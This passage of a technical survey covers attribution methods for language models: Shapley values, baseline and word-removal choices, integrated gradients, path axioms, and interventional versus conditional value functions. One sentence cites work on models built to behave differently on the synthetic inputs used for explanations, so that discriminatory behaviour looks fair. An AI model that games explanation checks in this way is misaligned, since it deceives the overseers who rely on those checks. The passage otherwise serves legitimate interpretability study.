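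Putting "good" in place of "bad" gives "not good", which scores −2, three points lower than the actual prompt, so the −1.5 doesn't show that "good" would have been the better word. The negative credit comes from the other order, in which "bad" is added while "very" is still in place.

### Six ways to remove a word

Suppose the prompt is "The food was not bad" and "not" is absent. The usual options are:

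| Method | What the model receives | Position of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The food was bad" | moves up by one |
| Visible placeholder | "The food was ___ bad" | unchanged if the placeholder has as many tokens as the word |
| Padding or mask token | a special token between "was" and "bad" | unchanged if each missing token gets one |
| Substitution | "The food was very bad" | unchanged if the new word has as many tokens |
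| Sampled replacement | many versions, each with a random word there | unchanged if the lengths match |
| Masking in attention | all five words, but the model can't use "not" | unchanged |

Deletion needs no access to the model's internals, and it produces a prompt that somebody could have typed. But "The food was bad" makes a different claim from the original sentence, rather than the same claim with less information. Other deletions leave broken sentences. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that many implementations replace tokens with a stand-in instead, because deleting them can make the input less like the text the model was trained on.

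Removing larger units does less damage when a prompt has a fixed structure. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TABSHAP*, study models that classify table rows written out as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". Deleting only the "5" would leave an age of 0, a false value rather than a missing one. They therefore treat each field as one player and omit its name and value together, while the instructions around the fields stay fixed. The prompt remains readable whichever fields are missing, but it isn't neutral, because they fine-tuned their model on rows that list every field, and a row with only two is still an unusual input.

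To check their rankings, Chaudhary and colleagues removed the highest-ranked fields first and found that the model's confidence fell faster than when fields were removed at random. Because this test omits fields the same way the attribution does, it can't show whether the ranking would change if, say, the average age replaced a missing age. The researchers list the choice of how to omit fields as one limitation of their results.

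A visible placeholder shows the model that something is missing. Because blanks appear in quizzes and redacted documents, the model may treat the prompt as an exercise in filling the gap. A placeholder can also change how the surrounding text splits into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes this problem in models that read DNA. The usual test replaces single letters of the sequence with an N. One of the two models, DNABERT-2, groups frequent runs of letters into single tokens, and the N's break up those groups. Replacing 20 to 50 letters increased the number of input tokens by a factor of 1.28 to 1.67. The measured effect then reflects both the lost evidence and the changed tokenization. The same can happen in ordinary text when a placeholder replaces part of a word. An analyst can avoid this by splitting the prompt into tokens before replacing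 any of them.

Padding tokens fill up short texts when software processes several at once, and the software normally hides them from the model. A visible padding token in the middle of a prompt is therefore an input the model has rarely received. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing a word with a mask token as common practice, but mask tokens are also unfamiliar to most language models, which train only on predicting the next token of intact text. Many models have no mask token in their vocabulary and just receive the word "MASK" in brackets, which is another visible placeholder.

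Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, got around this by training a different kind of model. Steerling-8B learns by reconstructing text in which a mask token has replaced some of the tokens. The share of masked tokens varies at random between none and all of them, separately for each block of text, so a prompt with most of its words masked is a familiar sight. They argue that the mask token has thereby become a learned representation of "no information at this position", and that padding tokens and embeddings set to zero never acquire this meaning in ordinary models. (A token's embedding, like a text's, is a list of numbers. Baselines made of such numbers belong with integrated gradients.)

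Mask tokens seem to work best with models trained to predict masked words. For these models, a mask indicates that some word belongs in that position. Given "The food was [masked] bad", such a model may well predict "really" or "not". The credit of "not" then measures what the actual word added to that prediction, not how the sentence differs from one that never had a word there. The approach also requires a model trained this way. An ordinary model can be fine-tuned on masked text, but the attribution would then describe the fine-tuned model.

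Substituting a real word gives the most natural text, but the analyst has to pick the word. "Very" is a reasonable substitute for "not" before "bad", but so is "quite", and the credits will differ. The analyst also can't always choose substitutes separately. "An" can replace "the" before a vowel sound, but it may no longer fit if the next word is replaced too.

### Drawing the substitutes at random

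If no single substitute seems right, one can draw many and average. Merrick and Taly prove a simple fact about this. Take $K$ reference inputs $r_1,\dots,r_K$, and let the value of a coalition be its average score over all of them. By additivity, the Shapley values of this averaged game are the averages of the separate ones:

$$\phi_i(\bar v)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i(v_{r_k}).$$

Random replacement therefore still depends on baselines. It averages the contrasts with many references, weighted by how often the distribution produces each one. If half of the references were the blank prompt and half were "very good", "not" would get (1 − 0.5)/2 = +0.25, a small positive average that hides one credit of +1 and one of −0.5.

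Merrick and Taly found the same thing in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average credit of only 3. Yet in more than 60% of the comparisons with single references, it had the largest credit of any input, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The average was also hard to estimate. With 100 random references, the estimate was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. They recommend looking at the spread of the credits before trusting the mean.

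The distribution that replacements are drawn from also affects how credit is divided between inputs. In one of their examples, a hiring rule accepts only men who are good at lifting. The rule treats its two inputs alike, and the applicant in question meets both conditions. But 90% of the applicants are men and only half are good lifters. If replacements are drawn from the applicants, lifting gets a credit of 0.45 and being male gets 0.05, because being male hardly distinguishes this applicant from the others. If both values of each input are equally likely, each input gets 0.375. Similarly, if replacements in a prompt were drawn by how often words occur, a common word would get less credit, since its replacement would often be the same word.

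Drawing all values with equal probability can create unrealistic comparisons. In a model of people's incomes, this method gave nearly all the credit (−0.79) to capital gains, although the person, like more than 90% of the people in the data, had none. Values drawn this way are almost never zero, so the attribution compared this person with a made-up population in which nearly everyone had capital gains. Similarly, a token drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of a hundred thousand is likely to turn "The food was [random token] bad" into gibberish, which is then compared with the prompt. Drawing words that fit the rest of the sentence keeps the text fluent but causes a different problem when words depend on one another.

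### Masking in attention

The last method leaves the text alone and changes the computation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each position collects information from itself and the positions before it by taking a weighted average, a step known as attention. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, write this average with an extra factor:

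$$o_t=\frac{\sum_{j\le t}\chi_j\,e^{a_{tj}}\,u_j}{\sum_{j\le t}\chi_j\,e^{a_{tj}}}.$$

Here $u_j$ is the information at position $j$, $a_{tj}$ sets how strongly position $t$ draws on it, and $\chi_j$ is 1 if token $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Setting $\chi_j=0$ removes token $j$ from both sums, and the remaining weights still add up to one.

If attention masking hides a token in every layer of the network, the other positions go through exactly the same computation as if the token had been deleted and the tokens after it had kept their position numbers. Masking it in only some layers would not be enough, because later tokens could pick up its information in the unmasked layers. At least one position must stay visible, such as the token that marks the start of the text, or the attention formula would divide zero by zero.

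Masking a word still leaves a gap, which is odd because ordinary training text has no missing positions. In "The food was bad", for example, "bad" is in fifth position and the fourth is empty. If forty of fifty words are masked, the other ten are spread among many empty positions, and a model may not handle this as it would handle a short prompt. The method also can't be used on a model that is only available through a company's interface.

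### Whether the choice changes the results

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* compared six removal methods on 100 yes-or-no questions about images, using Qwen3-VL-4B. For each question, it combined the credits into one score, which is lower when the image moved the answer further from what the text alone suggests. The average score ranged from −0.33 with attention masking to −0.61 when an average embedding replaced each missing token. The order of the questions by score hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 between attention masking and each of the other methods.

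This supports ranking questions by their overall score, but it is much weaker evidence about the words of one prompt, since tokens could change rank within a question without affecting the order of the questions. Three of the five alternatives also used attention masking for missing words and differed from it only in how they removed parts of the image (with black patches, gray patches or a blurred copy). The choice of method can also change the sign of the average score. On the questions that the model got wrong, it was +0.18 with attention masking but −0.15 with average embeddings.

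The same experiment allows a rare direct check, because a vision-language model can also run with no image. The study removed the whole image by each method and measured how far the answer probabilities were from those of a text-only run, on a scale where zero means identical. Attention masking came closest, at 0.37, and the others ranged from 1.38 to 3.27. A single word has no equally clear case of true absence to compare with.

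*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) ranked attribution techniques by how the output changed when the tokens they selected were removed. It tested two replacements, first zeros in place of the tokens' embeddings and then padding tokens, which kept the length the same. On two of three model families, LLaMA and Qwen, its own techniques kept their rank relative to the competing ones under both replacements. The study avoided using tokens that mark the start or end of a text, because these can attract a lot of attention whatever the content, but this precaution failed for Qwen, whose padding token is also its end-of-text token. This result is also an average over many texts, so neither study rules out that a word's credit could change sign in a particular prompt, as it did for "not" above.

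### The case for one declared baseline

*Shapley in Context* defends using a single baseline that the analyst fixes in advance. In its main example, a model rates the sentiment of a sentence about a company's strong earnings. The baseline drops "strong" and replaces "earnings" with "financial statement", which brings the sentiment to −0.04, almost neutral. "Strong" gets a credit of 0.95 and "earnings" 0.05. A reader can see exactly what is being compared, and opposite effects can't cancel out because nothing is averaged.

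The paper's main argument, however, is that this version of the Shapley value preserves further axioms drawn from financial common sense. One is that a word can't get negative credit if replacing the baseline's word with it never lowers the score, whatever the rest of the text. This axiom holds because the credit is a weighted average of the changes in score from that replacement, and an average of numbers that are zero or more can't be negative.

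The axiom is true, but it establishes little. In language the condition "whatever the rest of the text" seldom holds, since even "strong" turns negative in "strong decline". It fails in the original example too, because the effect of "bad" changes sign after "not". An analyst could check the condition only for the coalitions in the calculation, but that requires computing all the marginal contributions, and the sign of their average is then obvious without the axiom. Most importantly, these axioms also take the baseline as given, so they can't help anyone choose between the blank prompt and "very good".

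The paper also uses the pairwise monotonicity axiom in reverse. Under this axiom, a word that contributes more than another in every context must get at least as much credit. In a sentence about Tesla, "gross margin" got 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04, and the paper concludes "by the pairwise monotonicity axiom" that gross margin matters more for the company. But the axiom doesn't allow inferring the model's behaviour from the credits. A word can get more credit because of a large advantage in one context, despite a small disadvantage in another. The two terms also had different stand-ins, "figure" and "item", which may explain part of the gap.

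The larger experiment asked GPT-5.2 to score the risks that companies disclose in their annual reports, with each section of the disclosure as a player. *Shapley in Context* uses two baselines, an empty text and the previous year's report, and says each is valid for a different purpose. That is right, and it fits Merrick and Taly's view better than it fits the argument from axioms. The paper also says that a negative credit for a section on risks would be unreasonable, because such sections describe real dangers. But the shoe company Crocs's section on the economy got −0.70 against the previous year's report because the dangers of the pandemic had eased, so the negative credit makes sense as a measure of what changed since last year.

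With the empty baseline, the experiment didn't remove anything. The prompt contained the full disclosure and instructions for GPT-5.2 to list a score for every combination of sections in a single reply, giving the empty combination a 0. For Silicon Valley Bank the credits sum to 10.0, the bank's full score, but the prompt specified the zero they start from. The Shapley formula divided up the model's estimates of how it would score texts that it never received separately. Those estimates may be good, but only separate runs could confirm that, and the paper reports such runs only for the comparison between years.

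### Choosing a baseline to fit the question

Merrick and Taly show how a well-chosen reference can reveal contributions that another reference misses. Their model of loan defaults rejected a high-income borrower. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got a credit of 0.00. When they used only accepted applicants, the three features got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, out of a total difference of about 0.23. The second comparison suits someone who wants to know why others got a loan.

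For prompts, the choice of method often depends on the question being asked. To find out what would have happened if the user had left out a sentence, the analyst should delete that sentence, because the result is the prompt the user would have sent. In a form or a table, it makes sense to omit whole fields. If the question is why a model favours one answer instead of being undecided, the baseline should be a text of the same kind with log-odds near zero, which the analyst has to confirm by running it. Many texts will meet this condition, so it's worth trying two or three and reporting the baseline's wording and score along with the credits. A blank prompt is the easiest baseline to use, but few people want to know why the model's answer differs from its response to a blank prompt.

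If the question is about rewording, the natural baseline is the other wording. The earlier calculation used "very good" as its baseline, and its credits of −0.5 and −1.5 divide the effect of changing "very good" to "not bad" between two edits.

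## Integrated gradients and the path from baseline to prompt

The Shapley value treats each word as either present or absent. Integrated gradients instead moves all the words together from a baseline to the full prompt and adds up each word's contribution along the way. A word can be partly present because the model represents words as numbers, which can change gradually.

### Why a plain gradient isn't enough

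A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. (Some models also add a list for the token's position, which can receive credit of its own.) The gradient of the score $F$ has an entry $\partial F/\partial x_i$ for each number $x_i$, which is the rate at which the score changes as $x_i$ increases. Computing the whole gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while computing the Shapley value takes a run for each coalition.

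But a gradient only describes tiny changes around the actual prompt. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x).$$

Suppose the output of a function of one variable rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output has risen by 1, and the increase can only come from $x$, but the gradient at 2 is zero. The same can happen with a prompt that contains far more evidence than the model needs. If a review calls a film terrible in five different ways, a slight change to any one of them may have almost no effect on the probability of "negative".

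### The formula and its check

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the model receives the baseline, at $\alpha=1$ the prompt, and at $\alpha=0.5$ a point where every number is halfway between its baseline and prompt values. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives a credit of 1, which is the whole change in output.

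The method satisfies completeness, because adding up the rate of change along a path gives the total change between its ends. It also satisfies versions of the null-player axiom and of additivity, which here extends to weighted sums and is called linearity. Sundararajan and colleagues add two requirements. Sensitivity requires that if the baseline and the input differ in one number and produce different outputs, that number gets some credit, which rules out the plain gradient. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same credits, even if their internals differ.

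The formula gives a credit to every number in every embedding. Adding up the credits within a token's embedding gives one credit per token, and these token credits still sum to $F(x)-F(x')$. *Jacobian Scopes* instead treats the credits within an embedding as a vector and takes its length, the square root of the sum of their squares. If a token's embedding has two credits, +3 and −3, the sum is 0 and the length is about 4.2. The length reflects strong effects that cancel in the sum, but it loses their sign, and the lengths don't add up to the change in score.

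Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend comparing the sum of the credits with the actual difference in score and adding steps if the two don't match. For the one-input network, taking the gradient at the end of each of 20 steps gives a credit of 0.9 instead of 1, if the software counts the gradient at the kink as zero. With 200 steps the credit is 0.99. Errors in individual credits can cancel out in the sum, so a better test is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual credits change.

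### Same outputs, different credit

Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2x_2$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight path both inputs equal $\alpha$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1=\int_0^1 2\alpha\cdot\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac23,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac13.$$

The Shapley value is 1/2 for each input, since the product is zero when either input is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that integrated gradients always divides a product like this in proportion to the exponents. They call the Shapley value's even split naive for $x_1^{100}x_2$. Their criticism seems right if the inputs are quantities that could be slightly larger or smaller, because a 1% increase in $x_1$ then matters a hundred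 times as much as a 1% increase in $x_2$. If the inputs are words that are either in the prompt or not, all that matters is that the output requires both, so an even split is reasonable.

The "not bad" example shows what this difference means for prompts. Let $x_1$ be how far "not" has moved from its baseline to its embedding, from 0 to 1, and let $x_2$ be the same for "bad". Here are two invented models:

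$$F=-x_1-2x_2+4x_1x_2,\qquad G=-x_1-2x_2+4x_1^2x_2.$$

Both models reproduce the four log-odds in the original table, so the Shapley values are still +1 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Integrated gradients gives the same credits for $F$, but for $G$ it gives +1.67 and −0.67. The models differ only when a word is partly present, which never happens in a real prompt.

Two models could give identical answers to every text anyone could type and still get different integrated gradients. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to explain how a model responds to prompts. It doesn't violate implementation invariance, though, because that axiom only covers models that give the same output for every possible list of input numbers, including lists that correspond to no text.

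### Is the straight path the only reasonable one?

The path from baseline to input doesn't have to be straight. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out that for the function $x_1x_2$ and a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, plotted with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, the credit for $x_1$ is the area under the path and the credit for $x_2$ is the area above it. The straight path gives each input half the credit. A path that raises $x_1$ fully before raising $x_2$ has no area under it, so $x_2$ gets all of it. The Shapley value averages over such paths, one for each order in which the inputs can be raised.

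Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight path in two steps, and later work found a gap in each. First, they claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity and implementation invariance while giving irrelevant inputs zero credit. Second, they claimed that among single-path methods, only the straight path preserves symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable inputs get equal credit if they have the same baseline value and the same actual value.

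The claim about path methods relied on a theorem from economics about sharing costs, which assumes that costs never fall when somebody demands more and that nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's score, however, can fall when an input increases. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the claim is false for such networks, because a method using a path that doubles back also satisfies the axioms, although the theorem excludes it. They repaired the result by adding an axiom that no credit may be negative if moving the inputs from the baseline towards their actual values never lowers the score. The remaining methods, which include integrated gradients and the Shapley value, are averages over paths that never double back.

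The symmetry argument fails because the axiom applies only to inputs with equal values. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight when two inputs have the same starting value and the same ending value, and bends otherwise. This path also preserves symmetry, though they admit that it is artificial and see no reason to use it. With prompts, however, the axiom hardly ever applies, because two numbers in an embedding are rarely equal and rarely interchangeable in a language model.

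Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since proved several correct versions. One adds the requirement that the credits stay the same when an input changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Together with symmetry, this means that a method using a single path that never doubles back must use a straight one. The Shapley value also meets both requirements, and the theorem excludes it only because it averages over several paths. Another version requires each credit to be proportional to its input when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. This is sensible when investors put money into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural in machine learning, and it's hard to see why the numbers in an embedding should count as contributions to a common total.

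*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, goes too far in objecting that every one of these results fixes the path in advance. The proportionality result starts from all methods that use a baseline and derives the straight path from its axioms. The mathematics is sound, but it does not show whether the axioms suit words. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

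### Between the words

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding is the natural limit for an unimportant word. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, lists other options, including the embeddings of padding or mask tokens, the average embedding and random text.

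Even with a better baseline, the path to the prompt passes through embeddings that belong to no token. If the baseline is "very good" and the prompt is "not bad", the halfway point has one embedding midway between "very" and "not" and another midway between "good" and "bad". The model never received these embeddings in training. The two texts must also have the same number of tokens, or some tokens have nothing to pair with.

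In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) ran integrated gradients between the internal states a model computes for two real prompts, to find which parts of the network mattered. This makes both endpoints realistic, but not the points between them. Their method, which learns a ranking by intervening on the network, outperformed integrated gradients. They also note that an impossibility theorem about methods that are both complete and linear applies to integrated gradients.

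Researchers have tried to keep the path closer to real words. Sanyal and Ren adapted the path to the discrete set of word embeddings in 2021, and a 2024 variant called UDIG follows a curved path that stays nearer to those embeddings. Bau Lab rates UDIG above the standard method for language tasks. These paths pass through more plausible points, but the credits depend on which words the path passes near, and the theorems that favour the straight line no longer apply.

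A sequential variant moves one word at a time and leaves the others in place, which keeps most of the prompt intact. By completeness, the credits within the moving word's embedding sum to the word's leave-one-out effect, which is the full prompt's score minus the score with that word at its baseline. Two ordinary runs are enough to compute this effect without any gradients.

### Credit on the early tokens

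*Jacobian Scopes*, first posted in January 2026, shows how integrated gradients can mislead near a baseline of zeros. In its example, a small LLaMA model predicts the word "liberal", and the gradient at the actual prompt points to "Columbia" as the main influence. Integrated gradients puts much more weight on the first few tokens and obscures "Columbia".

To find out why, the researchers plotted the gradients at different points on the path. At $\alpha\approx0.01$, where the prompt is almost all zeros, the gradients were so large that they dominated the total. They were concentrated on the earliest tokens and fell off roughly exponentially after them. Further along the path, the largest gradients were often on function words such as "and". The researchers attribute this to attention sinks, which are early positions that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain.

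This is one example, and the credits on early tokens may not be entirely wrong. If the model needs a normal first token to work properly, that token helps explain why the output differs from the output for a list of zeros. But someone asking about "liberal" wants to know something else. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the start marker in the baseline in their translation experiment, and doing the same might help here.

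Integrated gradients had mixed results in the paper's token-removal tests, which score a method by how far the correct word's log-probability falls. When zeros replaced the removed tokens, it scored 0.69 with LLaMA-3.2 3B on predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 1.12 for multiplying each embedding by its gradient at the full prompt and 0.23 for a random ranking. The two gradient methods scored almost the same with the Qwen models. Integrated gradients beat every other method with Gemma-3 4B on translation, but that lead disappeared when padding tokens were used instead of zeros. The implementation used 20 steps, the bottom of the recommended range, and scored each token by the length of its attribution vector instead of the signed sum of its entries, so a more careful version might not share some of these poor results.

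### A gradient bound on the effect of paraphrasing

Gradients can also be used to study rewording directly. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compare the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes at a given position, and the model predicts the next token from the one at the last position. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for the two prompts, and $\pi(y\mid h)$ the probability of the answer token $y$. If the states are close together, the change in log-probability is approximately the gradient times the difference:

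$$\Delta\log\pi\approx\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\cdot(h_1-h_0).$$

A product of this kind can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, so

$$|\Delta\log\pi|\lesssim\|\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\|\cdot\|h_1-h_0\|.$$

Liu and Chu calculated the bound at every layer of eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with at most about 4 billion parameters each. They used 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks, in twelve templates, and added a set of open-ended instructions for some tests. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because the models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier the two trained pulled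 pictures of the same class together.

The bound doesn't establish this, because the actual change can be much smaller than the bound. With a gradient of length 0.1 and a distance of 70, the bound is 7. But if the gradient and the displacement point in unrelated directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions, their dot product is typically only about 0.13. If they are perpendicular, it is zero.

The ceiling can also be too low, because it applies to the approximation, not the model. In the one-input network from earlier, the gradient at 2 is zero, so the ceiling is zero, yet moving from 2 to 0 changes the output by 1. The approximation is reliable only for small distances, and Liu and Chu's main finding is that the distances become large. They acknowledge that a first-order approximation may introduce errors and suggest adding higher-order terms.

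The comparison with the image classifier is also shaky. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to the same length before measuring distances, but the formula for language models uses unscaled differences, which can grow just because the hidden states get larger. To show that a model moves paraphrases farther apart, one would have to compare their distance with the distance between different questions at the same layer.

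Their steering test is more direct. They ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden state from the other prompt, and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on one benchmark, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without the replacement, or a factor of about 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 at halfway, and to 0.73 at three quarters. It fell in all eleven models.

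The replacement shows that the replaced states carry much of the effect of the wording. Liu and Chu take it as proof that the distance between hidden states causes prompt sensitivity, but it removes every difference between the two states, including direction, so it can't single out distance as the cause. Any account in which the answer depends on the hidden state predicts the same result. A sharper test would move the state by the same distance in different directions and check whether the effect stayed the same size.

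They also found that the template explained more of the variation in the answer token's logit than the question did, in all models except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. But the templates differ in more than wording. Some end with "Answer:", others stop after the last option, and others ask the model to reply with a letter. A letter is a much more natural next token after "Answer:" than after an option. The template could therefore raise the logits of A, B, C and D together without changing the model's choice. Repeating the analysis with the log-odds between the options would show how much of the template's effect is on the choice between them.

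The study also compared types of edits by how far they moved the hidden state. Typing errors usually moved it furthest, followed by formatting errors and then paraphrases. Reordering tokens had a larger effect than substituting synonyms according to the main text, but a smaller one for every model according to the appendix. Even a consistent ranking would only show which edits move the hidden state most, not which ones change the answer.

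## Words that depend on one another, and the choice of units

The words of a prompt help predict one another because grammar, fixed phrases and the subject of a text limit which words go together. For example, anyone who reads "Hong" at the start of a city's name can guess that "Kong" comes next. If an analyst removes "Kong" but keeps "Hong", they can fill the gap with any word, regardless of context, or with a word that "Hong" makes likely, and the two choices can give different credits.

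### Filling a gap with or without regard to the rest

An interventional value function replaces absent words without regard to the words that remain. A conditional value function fills in what is likely given those words. Let $f$ be the score, $x_S$ the words that are present, $\bar S$ the set of absent words, and $X$ a text drawn at random from some collection. Then

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

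To compute the first function, the analyst draws random texts and copies their words into the gaps. To compute the second, the analyst averages the score over only the texts that already have the words $x_S$ in the right places. Deletion, fixed placeholders and attention masking are also interventional, because they treat a gap the same way whatever surrounds it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two functions agree in general only if the inputs are independent.

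An example adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference. Suppose half of the texts in the collection are "Hong Kong" and half are "Addis Ababa". A model estimates the probability that the city is in Asia using only the second word, and outputs 1 for "Kong" and 0 for "Ababa". The prompt is "Hong Kong".

| Words present | Interventional texts | Average | Conditional texts | Average |
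|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | "Hong Kong", "Addis Ababa" | 0.5 | "Hong Kong", "Addis Ababa" | 0.5 |
| "Hong" | "Hong Kong", "Hong Ababa" | 0.5 | "Hong Kong" | 1 |
| "Kong" | "Hong Kong", "Addis Kong" | 1 | "Hong Kong" | 1 |
| both | "Hong Kong" | 1 | "Hong Kong" | 1 |

The interventional function gives "Hong" a credit of 0 and "Kong" 0.5, while the conditional function gives each word 0.25, even though the model doesn't use "Hong". But the interventional credits depend on the model's outputs for "Hong Ababa" and "Addis Kong", which aren't cities.

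Interventional functions can also differ from one another when several words are missing. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example that carries over to this prompt. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if it reads both "Hong" and "Kong". If both replacements come from the same random text, the empty prompt scores 0.5. If each comes from a separate text, it scores 0.25, because half of the draws now contain only one of the two words. The amount to be divided is therefore 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

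### Strange text or a second model of language

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two functions a catch-22. (They also criticize the additivity axiom and the use of credits as a guide to action.)

Interventional replacement makes the model process inputs unlike any in its training data. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three inputs, the third of which is always the product of the other two. Replacing the third alone almost always breaks this rule, and the model's output for such an input is little evidence of what it learned. They also cite work by Slack and others, who exploited this by building models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic mixed inputs used to compute the credits, so that the explanations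 look fair.

The problem is worst in small coalitions, where most of the prompt is missing. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a model that recognizes handwritten digits. When random pixels replaced the missing ones, the model made informative predictions only if nearly all of the real pixels were present. Yet small coalitions carry as much weight in the Shapley value as large ones. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, concentrates its samples on very small and very large coalitions, as *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* explains.

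Conditional replacement avoids the strange inputs, but it requires knowing which words are likely in every gap, given every possible set of remaining words. A collection of real texts can't supply this directly. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if every value in an input is unique in the data, the first value added already identifies the input and so gets all the credit in that order. Averaged over all orders, the values then get equal credit, whatever the model does. In their linear model of diabetes, a tiny amount of noise in the data was enough to cause this. Single words are rarely unique, but once five or six words of a fifty-word prompt are fixed in position, the collection may well contain no match.

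The analyst therefore needs a second model, and Frye and colleagues tried two kinds. One generates the missing inputs, and the other predicts the original model's average output directly from the inputs that are present. The predictor was more accurate and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations, but it must be retrained for each model being explained. Researchers still choose the conditional approach to avoid implausible inputs. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), for instance, fills in missing inputs from the data points whose other inputs are most similar.

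Even a fluent replacement can distort the credit a word receives, because the replacement also affects the prediction. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, studied a sentiment model that classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. When "brief" replaced "confusing", the probability of "negative" was 3% for "plot is fun but brief" and 51% for "practice is fun but brief". Putting "plot" back therefore seems to make the review much less negative. Lu counts this as an error because a reference ranking, selected by testing rankings that language researchers had proposed, lists "plot" as the second most important word for the negative classification. This is less clearly an error than Lu suggests, since "plot" does make that sentence less negative than "practice" does, and the odd part is the use of "practice" as a replacement. Lu proposes preferring replacements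 that keep the probability of each label where it would be without any information, which is also a choice of baseline.

### Which function explains the model?

The axioms don't settle which value function to use, since they take it as given. Sundararajan and Najmi list several methods that are all called Shapley values and rely on the same uniqueness theorem, but use different value functions. When "Hong" gets 0.25 in the example, the null-player axiom holds because "Hong" changes the conditional value function, even though it doesn't change the model's output. In Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes study, the model used three of ten measurements, but the conditional value function also gave credit to the other seven.

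They therefore restated the axioms as conditions on the model itself and proved that, for a given baseline, only one method satisfies them. That method replaces each absent input with its baseline value and computes the Shapley value. This theorem suits the purpose better, but two of its axioms concern changes of unit and increases in an input's value, which mean little for words. The theorem also takes the baseline as given.

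Janzing and colleagues make a causal argument for intervention. They distinguish the features of a thing in the world from the numbers someone feeds into a program. In the world, "Hong" and "Kong" occur together because they form a name, but typing "Hong" into a prompt doesn't cause "Kong" to appear there. To find the effect of an input on the program's output, one sets that input and leaves the others distributed as they were, as the interventional function does. The argument holds regardless of why the words occur together. The original paper on SHAP, a widely cited package for computing Shapley values, defined absence conditionally and used the interventional version as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues considered that version right in the first place and wanted to stop others from "improving" it.

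Frye and colleagues reply with a test where the correct explanation is known. They generated data points with twenty inputs, all noisy readings of the same hidden value, except that in 1% of the points the first five readings contradicted the other fifteen. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation should give the five contradictory inputs the most credit. Interventional credits failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional credits failed far less often. Interventional credits failed because the method mixes values from different data points, which creates new contradictions. An interventional explanation of a grammar checker could go wrong in the same way, since random replacements would add errors to the sentence.

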